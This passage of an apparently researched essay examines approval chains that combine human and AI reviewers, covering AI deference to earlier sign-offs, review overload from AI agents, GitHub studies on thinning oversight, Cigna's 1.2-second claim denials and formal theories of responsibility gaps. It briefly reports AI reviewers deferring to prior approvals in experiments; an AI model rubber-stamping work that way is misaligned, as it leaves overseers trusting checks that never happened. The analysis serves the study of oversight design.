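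A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted considerable pressure in at least one case. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a test scenario in which a change to a food company's label checks needed the model's approval. The change would have let through a product containing undeclared sesame. The product manager insisted, adding that "it's my name on it", but Opus refused every version of the request and reported the problem to the technical manager.

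Most of the models in the other experiments are small or out of date, and none of the experiments tested the effect of a colleague's recorded sign-off. They make deference plausible but don't show how strong it is in today's approval chains. A simple precaution is to hide earlier approvals from the AI reviewer until it has given its verdict. Telling it to ignore them is less dependable, because Kapetanovic and colleagues found that such an instruction helped in the compliance task but not in a scoring task. Liu and Gao had some success making the model verify each of the tool's claims in a separate step. This recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and statistically uncertain.

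### When the absence of a warning counts as approval

An AI reviewer that raises no objection may have found the work sound, or it may only have found nothing bad enough to flag. The software in the PRAIM study distinguished these cases. It tagged 59% of the mammography examinations in the AI group as normal, rated 1.5% as highly suspicious, and made no confident prediction about the remaining 39%. Its safety net gave no warning for the normal examinations or the uncertain ones. If a clinic recorded only that the AI system had not objected, an uncertain mammogram would look as safe as a normal one. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the examinations tagged as normal.

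The absence of a warning also reflects a threshold that somebody chose. Before routine use began, the Hungarian clinic lowered the share of mammograms that its AI system flagged from about 11% to 7.4%, because its radiologists did not have time to review so many. Some mammograms presumably then went without an extra review that they would have received during the pilot.

The bank's release gate might pass the new rule because its code runs without errors, but not estimate how many customers' payments the rule would match. If the release record lists that pass and the engineer's sign-off as two approvals, a reader could conclude that two separate checks had found the rule safe for customers, when perhaps neither check covered that.

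### When the warning goes back to a person

Radiologists in PRAIM rejected or did not act on 1,156 of the 2,233 warnings they saw. Nobody yet knows how many of the women in those 1,156 cases had cancer, but Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up. Until then, the 48% acceptance rate cannot show whether the radiologists rejected too many warnings or too few. After a radiologist accepted a warning, a consensus conference still had to consider the case, and only half of the accepted warnings led to a recall.

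The radiologist who received the warning had just called the mammogram clear, so accepting the warning meant reversing her own decision. The additional radiologist at the Hungarian clinic had no earlier decision to defend, though she knew that the first readers had not recalled the woman. Comparing these two studies can't show which arrangement catches more errors. The Hungarian radiologists recalled only 4% of the women whose mammograms the AI system had flagged, but their system flagged a much larger share of mammograms than the one in the other study, so more of its warnings were probably weak.

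A rejected warning also leaves a record. If the woman turns out to have cancer, the record will show that the radiologist saw the warning and dismissed it. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this would count against the radiologist in court, which is a reason to accept even doubtful warnings. The engineer at the bank would be in a similar position if the gate flagged the new rule for matching too many payments. If she knows too little about fraud to judge the warning, as she may, it should go to the fraud staff.

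### Why an AI reviewer needs a human owner

Code review depends partly on programmers' sense that they owe each other careful work. *Accountability in Code Review* (Alami, Jensen and Ernst, 2025) studies what drives this sense of accountability and how language models affect it. In earlier interviews for *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (Alami and Ernst, 2024), engineers attributed it mainly to their personal standards and professional reputation. They spoke of integrity, pride in their work and wanting colleagues to see them as good engineers.

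*Engagement in Code Review* (2025) found that accountability between colleagues worked like a social contract, in which engineers answered to the team as well as to themselves. When a language model did the reviewing, accountability became "individual and self-driven rather than collective".

The contract works because both sides have something to lose. An author who submits careless code wastes a colleague's time and may lose some of their respect, and a reviewer who approves it shares the embarrassment when it fails. An AI reviewer has no standing in the team to protect, and an author cannot let it down. The author then has only personal standards as a reason to take care, which may be enough for some engineers but not others. These studies rely largely on what engineers say about their motives, so they don't show whether more faults get through. But AI reviewers are likely to become common.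 *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, and almost all of them expected language models to take an active part in code review.

An AI reviewer can detect errors and give a plausible explanation when it misses one, but nobody can hold it to account for the miss. The people who can answer for the miss are those who chose the system, set its threshold and decided where its warnings would go. Suppose the Hungarian clinic missed a woman's cancer because it had changed the threshold. The additional radiologist would never have seen her mammogram and could not explain the miss, so whoever approved the change would have to.

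*Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for writing scientific papers with AI, warns that if one language model approves another's claim, the work may "appear reviewed while still lacking independent human accountability". The system therefore treats the AI reviewer's verdict as advice to a human owner, who must override it in certain cases, such as when the reviewer approves an unsupported claim. Many programmers want similar safeguards for AI-written code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 59.5% of respondents asked for safeguards such as disclosure of AI use and a clear human owner before they would review it.

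The bank's release gate also needs an owner, however the bank chooses one. The owner would have to answer for what the gate tests and how often it misses faults, but would not have to inspect every change it passes. If the gate has no owner, questions about the frozen accounts will probably go to the engineer, because she is the only person named on the release.

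## More approvals than reviewers have time for

The engineer's name on the release shows that she approved the rule change, but not how long she looked at it. Reviewers need time to understand a change, whether a person or an AI wrote it. AI agents can multiply the number of changes waiting for approval, while the hours people have for review stay roughly the same. Eventually reviewers have less time for each change than they need to understand it, but they can still keep approving changes.

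### How the minutes run out

Suppose the bank's engineer reviews code for eight hours a week. That would be ordinary at the large software company surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), where the median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. If she needs twenty minutes to understand a change to a fraud rule, including a test on last month's payments, she can properly review 24 changes a week.

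Now the bank's developers start using AI agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that the median regular contributor to the open-source AI projects studied submitted 2.83 times as much code in spring 2026 as in early 2024. If the number of changes at the bank grows by the same factor, the engineer receives 68 a week and has seven minutes for each.

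She could insist on twenty minutes per change, but the queue would grow by 44 changes a week, and after a month a new change would wait over seven weeks. She could spend 23 hours a week on review and neglect the rest of her job. Or she could keep up by reviewing only the 24 changes that look riskiest and approving the others unread, or by giving each change seven minutes. Either way, the bank's records would show 68 approvals a week, with nothing to distinguish the careful ones. In seven minutes she may be able to confirm that the code does what its description says, but she probably can't run the new rule on last month's payments, which is the test that would have exposed the fault.

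An AI reviewer helps only if it saves the human reviewer enough time. If it saves her five minutes on each change, she still needs 17 hours a week, plus time to check its comments. To fit all her reviews into eight hours, it would have to save her 13 of the 20 minutes she spends on each change.

The developers who submit the changes have little reason to slow down, because they save time and she loses it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when a change arrives without a rationale, adequate testing or a clear owner.

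Hurried reviews may also make later ones slower. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, built a theory of code review from programmers' blog posts and Reddit threads. In their theory, shallow review leaves people with a poorer understanding of the code, which makes them worse at reviewing the next change. The engineer's twenty minutes might then become thirty. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this hypothesis.

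### What reviewers at one company say

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then collected 2,590 survey responses in the summer of 2026. Among respondents who had reviewed code before AI-assisted programming, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier.

| Problem | More often than before | Less often than before |
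|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

The last row is an improvement, perhaps because AI tools write descriptions that people used to leave out. But a good description doesn't help much if the author can't answer questions about the code. One interviewee said of impatient colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

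Of the 322 people asked, 71% said their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. This could be good news if AI tools deal with the small faults, because the engineer can then spend her time on whether a fraud rule will catch too many honest customers, which matters more than the layout of the code. But a reviewer who no longer has time to read the code might also say she focuses on higher-level concerns. Newman and colleagues heard both accounts in their interviews. Most of those asked also said they now put more effort into checking that a change addressed the right problem, so for many the shift involves real work.

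AI review had not solved the problem of volume. Of all respondents, 82% had used AI to help them review, and most of those asked about its effects said it had made their reviews better and faster. Yet people who used it had slightly more trouble keeping up than people who did not. Newman and colleagues suspect that heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI review, in which case it may help, but not enough to offset the load. In 46% of responses, people said that at least half the time they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. That worry is reasonable, because reviewers can pay less attention after an AI check.

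These are self-reports from one company, and only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers. Reviewers who were struggling may have been more likely to respond.

### Whether human oversight is eroding

Project records show what reviewers did rather than what they remember or are willing to admit. Researchers who study these records have still reached opposite conclusions.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written changes on GitHub during 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation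 is that reviewers got used to approving agents' work while their workloads grew.

They acknowledge that the agents may also have improved, which would justify more approvals. They take the drop in comments as evidence against this, but the evidence is weak because better code gives reviewers less to comment on, and reviewers usually have less to say when they approve a change than when they send it back.

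Agarwal and colleagues found an apparently opposite trend in the histories of 2,860 public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged, or accepted into their code, had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to roughly 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-written changes. Projects that skipped reviews also seemed to choose which ones to skip, merging 69% of agent-written tests without review but only 25% of agent-written bug fixes.

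Much depends on who did the review. The next table gives Agarwal and colleagues' averages across projects. The shares with no review are higher than the February figures because the averages include the early months and count small and large projects equally.

| People who took part in the review | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
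| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The same records can show that independent review has roughly halved or that it has become much more common, depending on who counts as the author of an agent-written change. If the author is the developer who invoked the agent, someone independent reviewed 25% of agent-written changes, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the author is the agent, the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and the figure for agent-written changes rises to about 66%.

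In an approval chain, it is safer to treat the developer as the author of an agent's code. A developer who reads the code closely may catch the agent's mistakes, but is less likely to catch a mistake in their own instructions. If the bank's developer asked for a rule that was too broad, the agent may have written exactly what the developer wanted. Some developers evidently do not read the code closely, since Newman and colleagues' respondents more often meet authors who cannot explain their changes. GitHub's approval rule for changes written by Copilot also in effect treats the developer as the author.

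The choice of projects can affect measured review rates just as much. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written changes across popular GitHub projects. In projects for which the dataset included both agent-written and human-written changes, the share was 29% for agent-written changes and 35% for human-written ones. The paper's counts imply a rate of about 74% for agent-written changes in the remaining projects, so most of the unreviewed agent work came from projects with different review habits. In the shared projects, people took part in reviewing almost the same share of all changes, 30.1% of agent-written and 30.8% of human-written.

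People who took part in a review were not always judging the work. About 26% of people's comments on agent-written changes in these projects were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. The data could also miss real reviews, because Duma and colleagues had to count an approval without comments as no review, even if the approver had read every line.

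Bodkin and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of merged changes formally reviewed by a person other than the author. In 2,135 repositories, that share stayed near 80% from early 2024 to June 2026 for changes with no detected AI use. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by number of active contributors instead of number of changes.

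In early 2024, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, they left 1.44 on changes with detected AI use and 1.82 on others. Bodkin and colleagues' counts imply that comments per reviewed change fell much less, from about 1.4 to 1.1 for both kinds. Most of the per-line decline came from changes getting bigger. The average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600 without detected AI use and 770 with it. Some of those lines may be in machine-generated files that nobody needs to read, but otherwise reviewers have the same problem as the engineer, with a similar amount of attention spread over far more code.

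People also reviewed a smaller share of changes from "fleet operators", Bodkin and colleagues' term for accounts that merge at least 300 changes in a quarter. That share fell from about half in early 2024 to about 20% in June 2026. Among projects that were active throughout the study, the June figure was 44%, so much of the drop comes from a changing mix of projects. But fleet operators produced 15% of merged changes by spring 2026, up from 5%, so their low rate of review now matters more.

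Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written work. Of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. When doubts remained, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Oversight could still be weakening if reviewers have too little time to apply these standards. They may also be describing how they think they should review.

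The records suggest that human review is still common but has become less thorough and less independent. Nobody in these studies counted the faults that reached users, so the studies can't show how much harm this has done. If agents' code has improved enough, less thorough review may have done little harm.

### 1.2 seconds per denial

When software prepares a decision, a person can sign off on it in seconds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the US health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to identify claims where the diagnosis was not on the company's list of those accepted for the treatment. Cigna's doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the work would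 have taken 25,000 hours.

Cigna replied that PXDX was a simple code-matching tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, low-cost tests and procedures. The company also said that the review did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment, though a patient could still be left with the bill. The doctor's signature added almost nothing to any claim that code matching could decide correctly, and 1.2 seconds was too short to exercise medical judgement on any claim that needed it.

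Patients sued Cigna in a proposed class action, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The judge found that leaving decisions about medical necessity to an algorithm would conflict with the wording of the health plans at issue, under which a medical director would make those decisions. The judge ruled only on whether the allegations could go forward, not on whether Cigna's doctors had made the decisions they signed.

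## Who could have stopped the error: a formal analysis of approval chains

Cigna's doctors could have refused to sign any of those denials, however little time they spent on each one. Logicians and game theorists have based a definition of responsibility on this power to refuse. The definition depends only on the rules of an approval chain and what the participants did, so anyone who knows the rules can work out which chains leave several parties responsible for an error and which leave nobody responsible.

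The definition starts from the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated the principle in 1969 in order to argue against it, but it remains a common starting point. Jiang and Naumov, in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, make it precise for chains in which each participant acts once, in a fixed order, and knows what the earlier participants did. A participant is counterfactually responsible for a forbidden outcome if the outcome happened and if, given the earlier moves, that participant could have guaranteed its prevention. Write *γ* for "the forbidden outcome does not happen" and *v*ᵢ for the action of participant *i* out of *n*. The second condition is then

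∃*v*ᵢ ∀*v*ᵢ₊₁ … ∀*v*ₙ *γ*

or, in words, participant *i* has an action such that, for every combination of later actions, *γ* is true. In this sense, a chain has a gap if the forbidden outcome can happen with nobody responsible, and diffusion if it can happen with two or more participants responsible.

In Jiang and Naumov's example, an innocent prisoner is on death row, and a state board and the governor must both support clemency to save him. The board decides first. If it refuses, the prisoner dies and the governor cannot save him. But the board could not have guaranteed his survival either, because the governor might have refused too, so nobody is responsible for his death. If the board supports clemency and the governor refuses, the governor alone is responsible.

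### Three versions of the bank's chain

The same definition applies to the bank's faulty fraud rule. AI systems count as participants here because their moves affect the outcome. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, moral and legal responsibility for those moves should probably pass to the systems' owners and manufacturers.

In the chain described at the start, the engineer and the release gate must both approve the rule.

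| Engineer | Release gate | Faulty rule | Who could have guaranteed its prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Passes it | Goes live | The engineer and the gate |
| Approves | Blocks it | Stopped | – |
| Blocks | Never sees it | Stopped | – |

Either approver could have stopped the rule, so this chain has diffusion of responsibility. The AI reviewer is not responsible, because its comments could not stop the rule. Each additional approver the bank requires is another party responsible for a faulty release.

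The same chain has a responsibility gap when it stops something it should have let through. Suppose the new rule is sound and would have prevented a wave of fraud, but the engineer rejects it. She could not have guaranteed its release, because the gate might have blocked it, and the rule never reached the gate. Nobody is responsible for the fraud losses, just as nobody is responsible for the prisoner's death when the board refuses clemency. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, find this pattern in the procedure for launching American Minuteman II missiles. The President must authorise the launch, and two officers must then turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. All three are responsible for a launch, but nobody is responsible if the missiles stay in their silos when the country needs to retaliate.

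Now suppose the bank drops the release gate and shows the engineer only the changes the AI reviewer flags. Everything else goes live automatically.

| AI reviewer | Engineer | Faulty rule | Who could have guaranteed its prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not flag it | Never sees it | Goes live | Nobody |
| Flags it | Approves | Goes live | The engineer |
| Flags it | Blocks | Stopped | – |

If the AI reviewer misses the fault, there is a responsibility gap. Flagging the fault might not have stopped the error, because the engineer might have approved the rule anyway. Without a flag, the engineer had no chance to act. The clemency procedure has the same structure, with the board in the role of the AI reviewer and the governor in the role of the engineer.

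It seems wrong that nobody is responsible in the first row, since the missing flag determined the outcome. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) defines another form of responsibility that fits this intuition. Someone is responsible for "seeing to" an outcome if they could guarantee it from the start, kept that ability throughout, and removed the last chance of anything else happening. The clemency board meets this test when it refuses, and so does the AI reviewer when it fails to flag the rule. But the test can't replace the counterfactual one. When the engineer and the gate both approve the rule, neither has seen to its release, because neither could have guaranteed it alone.

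Shi also considers higher-order responsibility, which includes responsibility for nobody being responsible. If the AI reviewer had flagged the rule, the engineer would have been responsible for any harm that followed. The AI reviewer could therefore have prevented the gap, even though it could not have guaranteed that no harm would occur. For the bank, both of Shi's answers lead to whoever owns the AI reviewer. Philosophers still dispute whether a formal gap like this one is also a moral gap.

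In the third version, the AI reviewer comments on every change and the engineer makes the final decision.

| AI reviewer | Engineer | Faulty rule | Who could have guaranteed its prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds no problem | Approves | Goes live | The engineer |
| Warns of a fault | Approves | Goes live | The engineer |
| Either | Blocks | Stopped | – |

The engineer alone is responsible whenever a faulty rule goes live, so there is no gap and no diffusion. But she is equally responsible whether she ignored a correct warning or relied on a mistaken all-clear, even though most people would blame her much more for ignoring the warning.

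### Avoiding both problems

The third chain works because one person decides, and there are few other ways to get the same result. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study procedures in which people act in turn and know all the earlier moves. They call a participant a dictator if that person can bring about any possible outcome, whatever the others do. They prove that a procedure with two participants can avoid diffusion only if one of them is a dictator from the start.

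With more participants, a procedure without diffusion must be an "elected dictatorship". However the process unfolds, it reaches a point where one person can bring about any outcome, though who that is can depend on earlier moves. The bank could build one by having a clerk send each change to either the engineer or a fraud analyst for a final decision. One person would then control each change, but it would not always be the same person.

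The two-person result follows from the general one. If every path leads to a dictator, the two participants can treat the procedure as a race to become dictator first. Because this race has two players, no hidden moves and no draws, one player always has a winning strategy. That player can guarantee becoming the dictator and then choose the outcome, and so was effectively a dictator from the start.

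Diffusion can occur even when there is a dictator. In Naumov and Tao's simplified model, the US Congress is a dictator because it can reject a bill, or pass it and then override a veto. Yet if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto.

Gaps are almost as hard to avoid. For yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows the earlier moves, Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. This no longer holds when there is a third possible outcome. In their example, one participant can prevent any particular outcome but can't force one, and is therefore responsible for whatever happens.

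The chain in which the engineer sees only flagged changes is consistent with the theorem about two participants, even though it has no dictator and never makes the AI reviewer and the engineer both responsible for a faulty release. The theorem covers every outcome, including good ones. When the AI reviewer flags a faulty rule and the engineer blocks it, either could have let it through, so they share responsibility for stopping it. In their later work on sequential procedures, Jiang and Naumov count only responsibility for the forbidden outcome, and by that standard the chain has a gap but no diffusion.

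A bank that worries only about faulty releases can therefore avoid one of the two problems without giving anyone the final say. Requiring both approvals avoids a gap, and showing the engineer only flagged changes avoids diffusion. Jiang and Naumov stress that many non-trivial procedures avoid both problems, but their formula for these procedures implies that each path still reaches someone who decides the outcome alone. Earlier participants can affect who that is, but later ones can't change the result.

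They illustrate this with a dance competition that disqualifies any team whose opening pair, a man and a woman, wear different colours. Ann, Bob and Charles each have a red, a white and a blue costume. If they choose independently, none of them can guarantee a match, so there is a responsibility gap. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her, and both are responsible if neither does. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a disqualification. She can also always pick a colour that neither man is wearing, so she alone decides the result.

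The bank can check a chain of two or three steps by hand. But Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for gaps or diffusion is computationally hard in general, so a company can't count on a quick automatic test for long chains with complicated rules.

### When people answer for different parts of an outcome

Different people may be responsible for different features of an outcome, which Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call fragmentation. In their example, three job candidates tie in a committee vote, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, while Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department's hiring a social choice theorist, but not for its hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the department's hiring a man, but not for its hiring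 a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure with at least three possible outcomes can avoid both gaps and fragmentation only if it has a dictator. They would rather accept fragmentation than gaps, because a gap would let culpable managers "off the hook" after a corporate disaster. Fragmentation seems reasonable to them when people have different roles, and some chains divide responsibility this way on purpose. But fragmentation makes blame harder to compare. If the engineer answers for the rule's code and a fraud analyst for the number of customers it affects, the bank may struggle to decide who is more at fault for the frozen accounts.

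Their theorem also uses a weaker test of responsibility than guaranteed prevention. It requires that a person contributed causally to the outcome and had an alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. Under this test, the gap in the bank's second chain could close. A flag would have made the faulty release less likely, even though the engineer might have ignored it, so a person in the AI reviewer's position would be responsible for failing to raise one. Whether that chain has a gap therefore depends on whether responsibility requires the power to prevent an outcome or only to make it less likely.

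### Degrees of responsibility and blame

The definitions so far are all-or-nothing. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any supporter could have changed the result by switching sides, so each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6.

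When every approval is required, the measure gives each approver a degree of responsibility of 1, whether there are two approvers or twelve. If a project requires two approvals and gets five, three approvers would have to withdraw before either of the remaining two became decisive, so each of the five has a degree of 1/4. The degrees need not add up to 1, so adding a required approver does not reduce the others' responsibility, even if it makes them feel less responsible.

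The measure also gives a different result for the fault that the AI reviewer failed to flag, because it depends on what would have happened in the actual circumstances, not on whether prevention was certain. If the engineer would have blocked the rule after a flag, then the release depended on the missing flag, and so the missing flag has a degree of 1.

People seem to judge responsibility in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes research by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on a game in which groups counted triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility within a group better than a simple test of whether one person's action would have changed the result did.

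Blame, for Chockler and Halpern, also depends on what the person knew. They define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, calculated from the probabilities the person assigned before acting:

blame = Σ (degree of responsibility in a situation × probability of that situation)

Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that only one of their rifles has a live bullet but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thought the live bullet was equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

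If the bank's engineer has the final decision and thinks there is a 2% chance that the rule is faulty, her degree of blame for approving it is 0.02. This figure depends on whose probabilities go into the calculation. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effect. A doctor who did not know about the side effect has no blame on this measure, but a lawyer could argue for using what the doctor should have known. If the engineer should have tested the rule on last month's payments, and the test would have exposed the fault, her degree of blame rises close to 1. The formula does not determine whether she should have run the test when she had seven minutes for the whole review. Chockler and Halpern also say that it leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter for moral judgement.

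### How much the person changes the result

An approver can have the power to reject every change and almost never use it. To measure how much people actually influence results, Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Let *Y* be the automated system's verdict and *Z* the final outcome. The human share of causal responsibility is

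Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the system's verdict, and *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the verdict completely determines the outcome, the human share is 0. If the verdict gives no information about the outcome, the human share is 1.

Suppose the AI reviewer recommends releasing half of all changes and blocking the other half, and the engineer reverses 2% of its recommendations of each kind. The outcomes are evenly split, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

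*H*(*Z*|*Y*) = −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits

The engineer's share is therefore about 0.14, even though she makes the final decision on every change. The share also depends on how predictable the outcomes were to begin with. If the AI reviewer recommended releasing 95% of changes and she still reversed 2% of its recommendations, her share would be about 0.39.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a model of a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, where a human operator always makes the final decision. The operator's share falls below 20% when the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as good. If both are equally good, the share is between 40% and 60% when they are highly accurate, and between 60% and 80% when they are not, because a poor system adds little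 to what the operator can already see. The share can also rise if the system's designers weigh errors very differently from the operator, who then has reason to rely less on its classifications.

These figures apply to a rational operator who knows how reliable the system is and faces no time pressure. Even under these favourable conditions, a human in the loop may have little influence. Companies can avoid these assumptions by estimating the human's share from what people do. Douer and Meyer (2019) call this "measured responsibility" in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. The bank could calculate it by comparing the AI reviewer's recommendations with the engineer's decisions.

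The measure describes average influence over many decisions, so it can't be used to determine who was responsible for a particular failure. Douer and Meyer designed it to help people plan systems, whereas Chockler and Halpern's measure is for analyzing a known event. Douer and Meyer's measure also doesn't account for whether the human's influence did any good. An engineer who reversed 2% of the recommendations at random would have the same share as one who reversed exactly the mistaken ones. A low share is therefore a reason to ask what the approver contributes, but a higher one doesn't prove that the approver is checking well.

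### The power to block without the time to judge

The engineer's power to reject a change counts as full control over it under counterfactual responsibility. If she has the final decision, she is solely responsible under this definition for a faulty release, because she could have rejected the change. This holds whether she had twenty minutes or ninety seconds to decide, and whether or not she had test data.

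Naumov and Tao deal with part of this problem by requiring that a person also know which action would prevent the outcome. In their example, Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob picks between them without knowing which is which. He could have prevented the result by picking the other straw, but he did not know that, so he is not responsible for it.

Whether this helps the engineer depends on how the bank describes the failure. If the failure is that a faulty rule went live, she would still be responsible, because she knew that rejecting every change was certain to prevent it. But if rejecting a sound rule also counts as a failure, she is in Bob's position. Each change had a right answer, and she may have had no way of knowing it.

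Braham and van Hees say that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had a reasonable alternative, so a bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking death is not responsible for it. For simplicity, their formal model assumes that every available alternative is reasonable. That assumption does not fit an engineer who has forty changes to clear before lunch and would soon lose her job if she rejected everything.

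The analysis also covers only the participants in the model. The manager who set the engineer's time limit appears in none of the three tables. Including managers can change the result. Naumov and Tao show this with a university dean who can decide a question herself or leave it to a committee of three. No committee member can guarantee the result of a majority vote, so none is responsible for it. The dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, because she could have decided the question herself.

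The bank's manager would be responsible in the same way if she could have rejected the rule herself. If she could only have given the engineer more time, she would not be responsible under the definition, because the engineer might still have missed the fault. But if the engineer would have caught the fault with more time, the time limit would have a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

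## Whether AI creates a responsibility gap

The gaps in the clemency procedure and in the bank's second chain come from rules about who decides and when, and would exist even if every participant were human. In debates about AI, as *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) points out, "responsibility gap" usually refers instead to cases where an AI system, which is not a moral agent, causes a harm and no person seems to have controlled the system well enough to be responsible. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist. If they do, an approver's sign-off might fill them, or it might only record the approver's name without making that person responsible.

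### Matthias's argument

The worry goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Its first premise is that responsibility requires both control and knowledge.

The second premise describes how people apply this to ordinary machines. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who uses the machine as described takes over control, and therefore responsibility, from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

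According to the third premise, learning machines break this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed, and nobody in the building told it to wait. The delay is also hard to call a defect, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors while people are using it.

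Matthias adds that human supervision is often impossible or too expensive because the machine knows more than its operator or acts too fast. He also argues that society will not give up such machines, and concludes that no one will be responsible for some of the harms they cause.

In a footnote, Matthias discusses something close to an approval chain. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images, and he says the "trivial solution" would be for a human expert to verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He rejects this because the system was meant for places without an expert, and anyone who had an expert would not need the machine. The second reason was wrong, since hospitals and software companies now use AI systems and experts together. But his point about the scarcity of experts still applies. Companies use AI agents partly because they produce more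 work than people can, so an expert may be available but have only a few minutes to check the work.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If a weapon that picks its own targets does something that would be a war crime, it seems unfair to blame the programmers, who could not predict its choice, or the commander, whose orders did not determine it. Punishing the weapon makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

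In 2016, John Danaher described a "retribution gap". Victims of serious harm and the public want to see a wrongdoer punished, but when a robot causes the harm, there may be nobody who deserves punishment. The danger is that they will punish somebody anyway, and in an approval chain the records identify someone they could blame.

Matthias's argument fits the frozen accounts less well than it fits the lift. The bank could not predict what code its agent would write, but it didn't have to, because the new rule waited in a queue where anyone with the time and the data could have tested it on last month's payments. The engineer had neither because of decisions people made, not because of anything mysterious about the agent.

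The release gate is a better example, because nobody could have known that it would miss this particular fault, although the bank could have known how often it misses faults in general. Matthias dismisses such figures, arguing that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. That standard is very demanding, since a manager who knows that a gate misses one fault in ten can hardly call a missed fault unforeseeable. Much of the later debate depends on whether a responsible person must have been able to foresee the particular harm that happened, or only that kind of harm.

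### Four gaps, and which of them a sign-off can close

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are four responsibility gaps and that Matthias described only one of them. The table applies their distinctions to an approver's sign-off.

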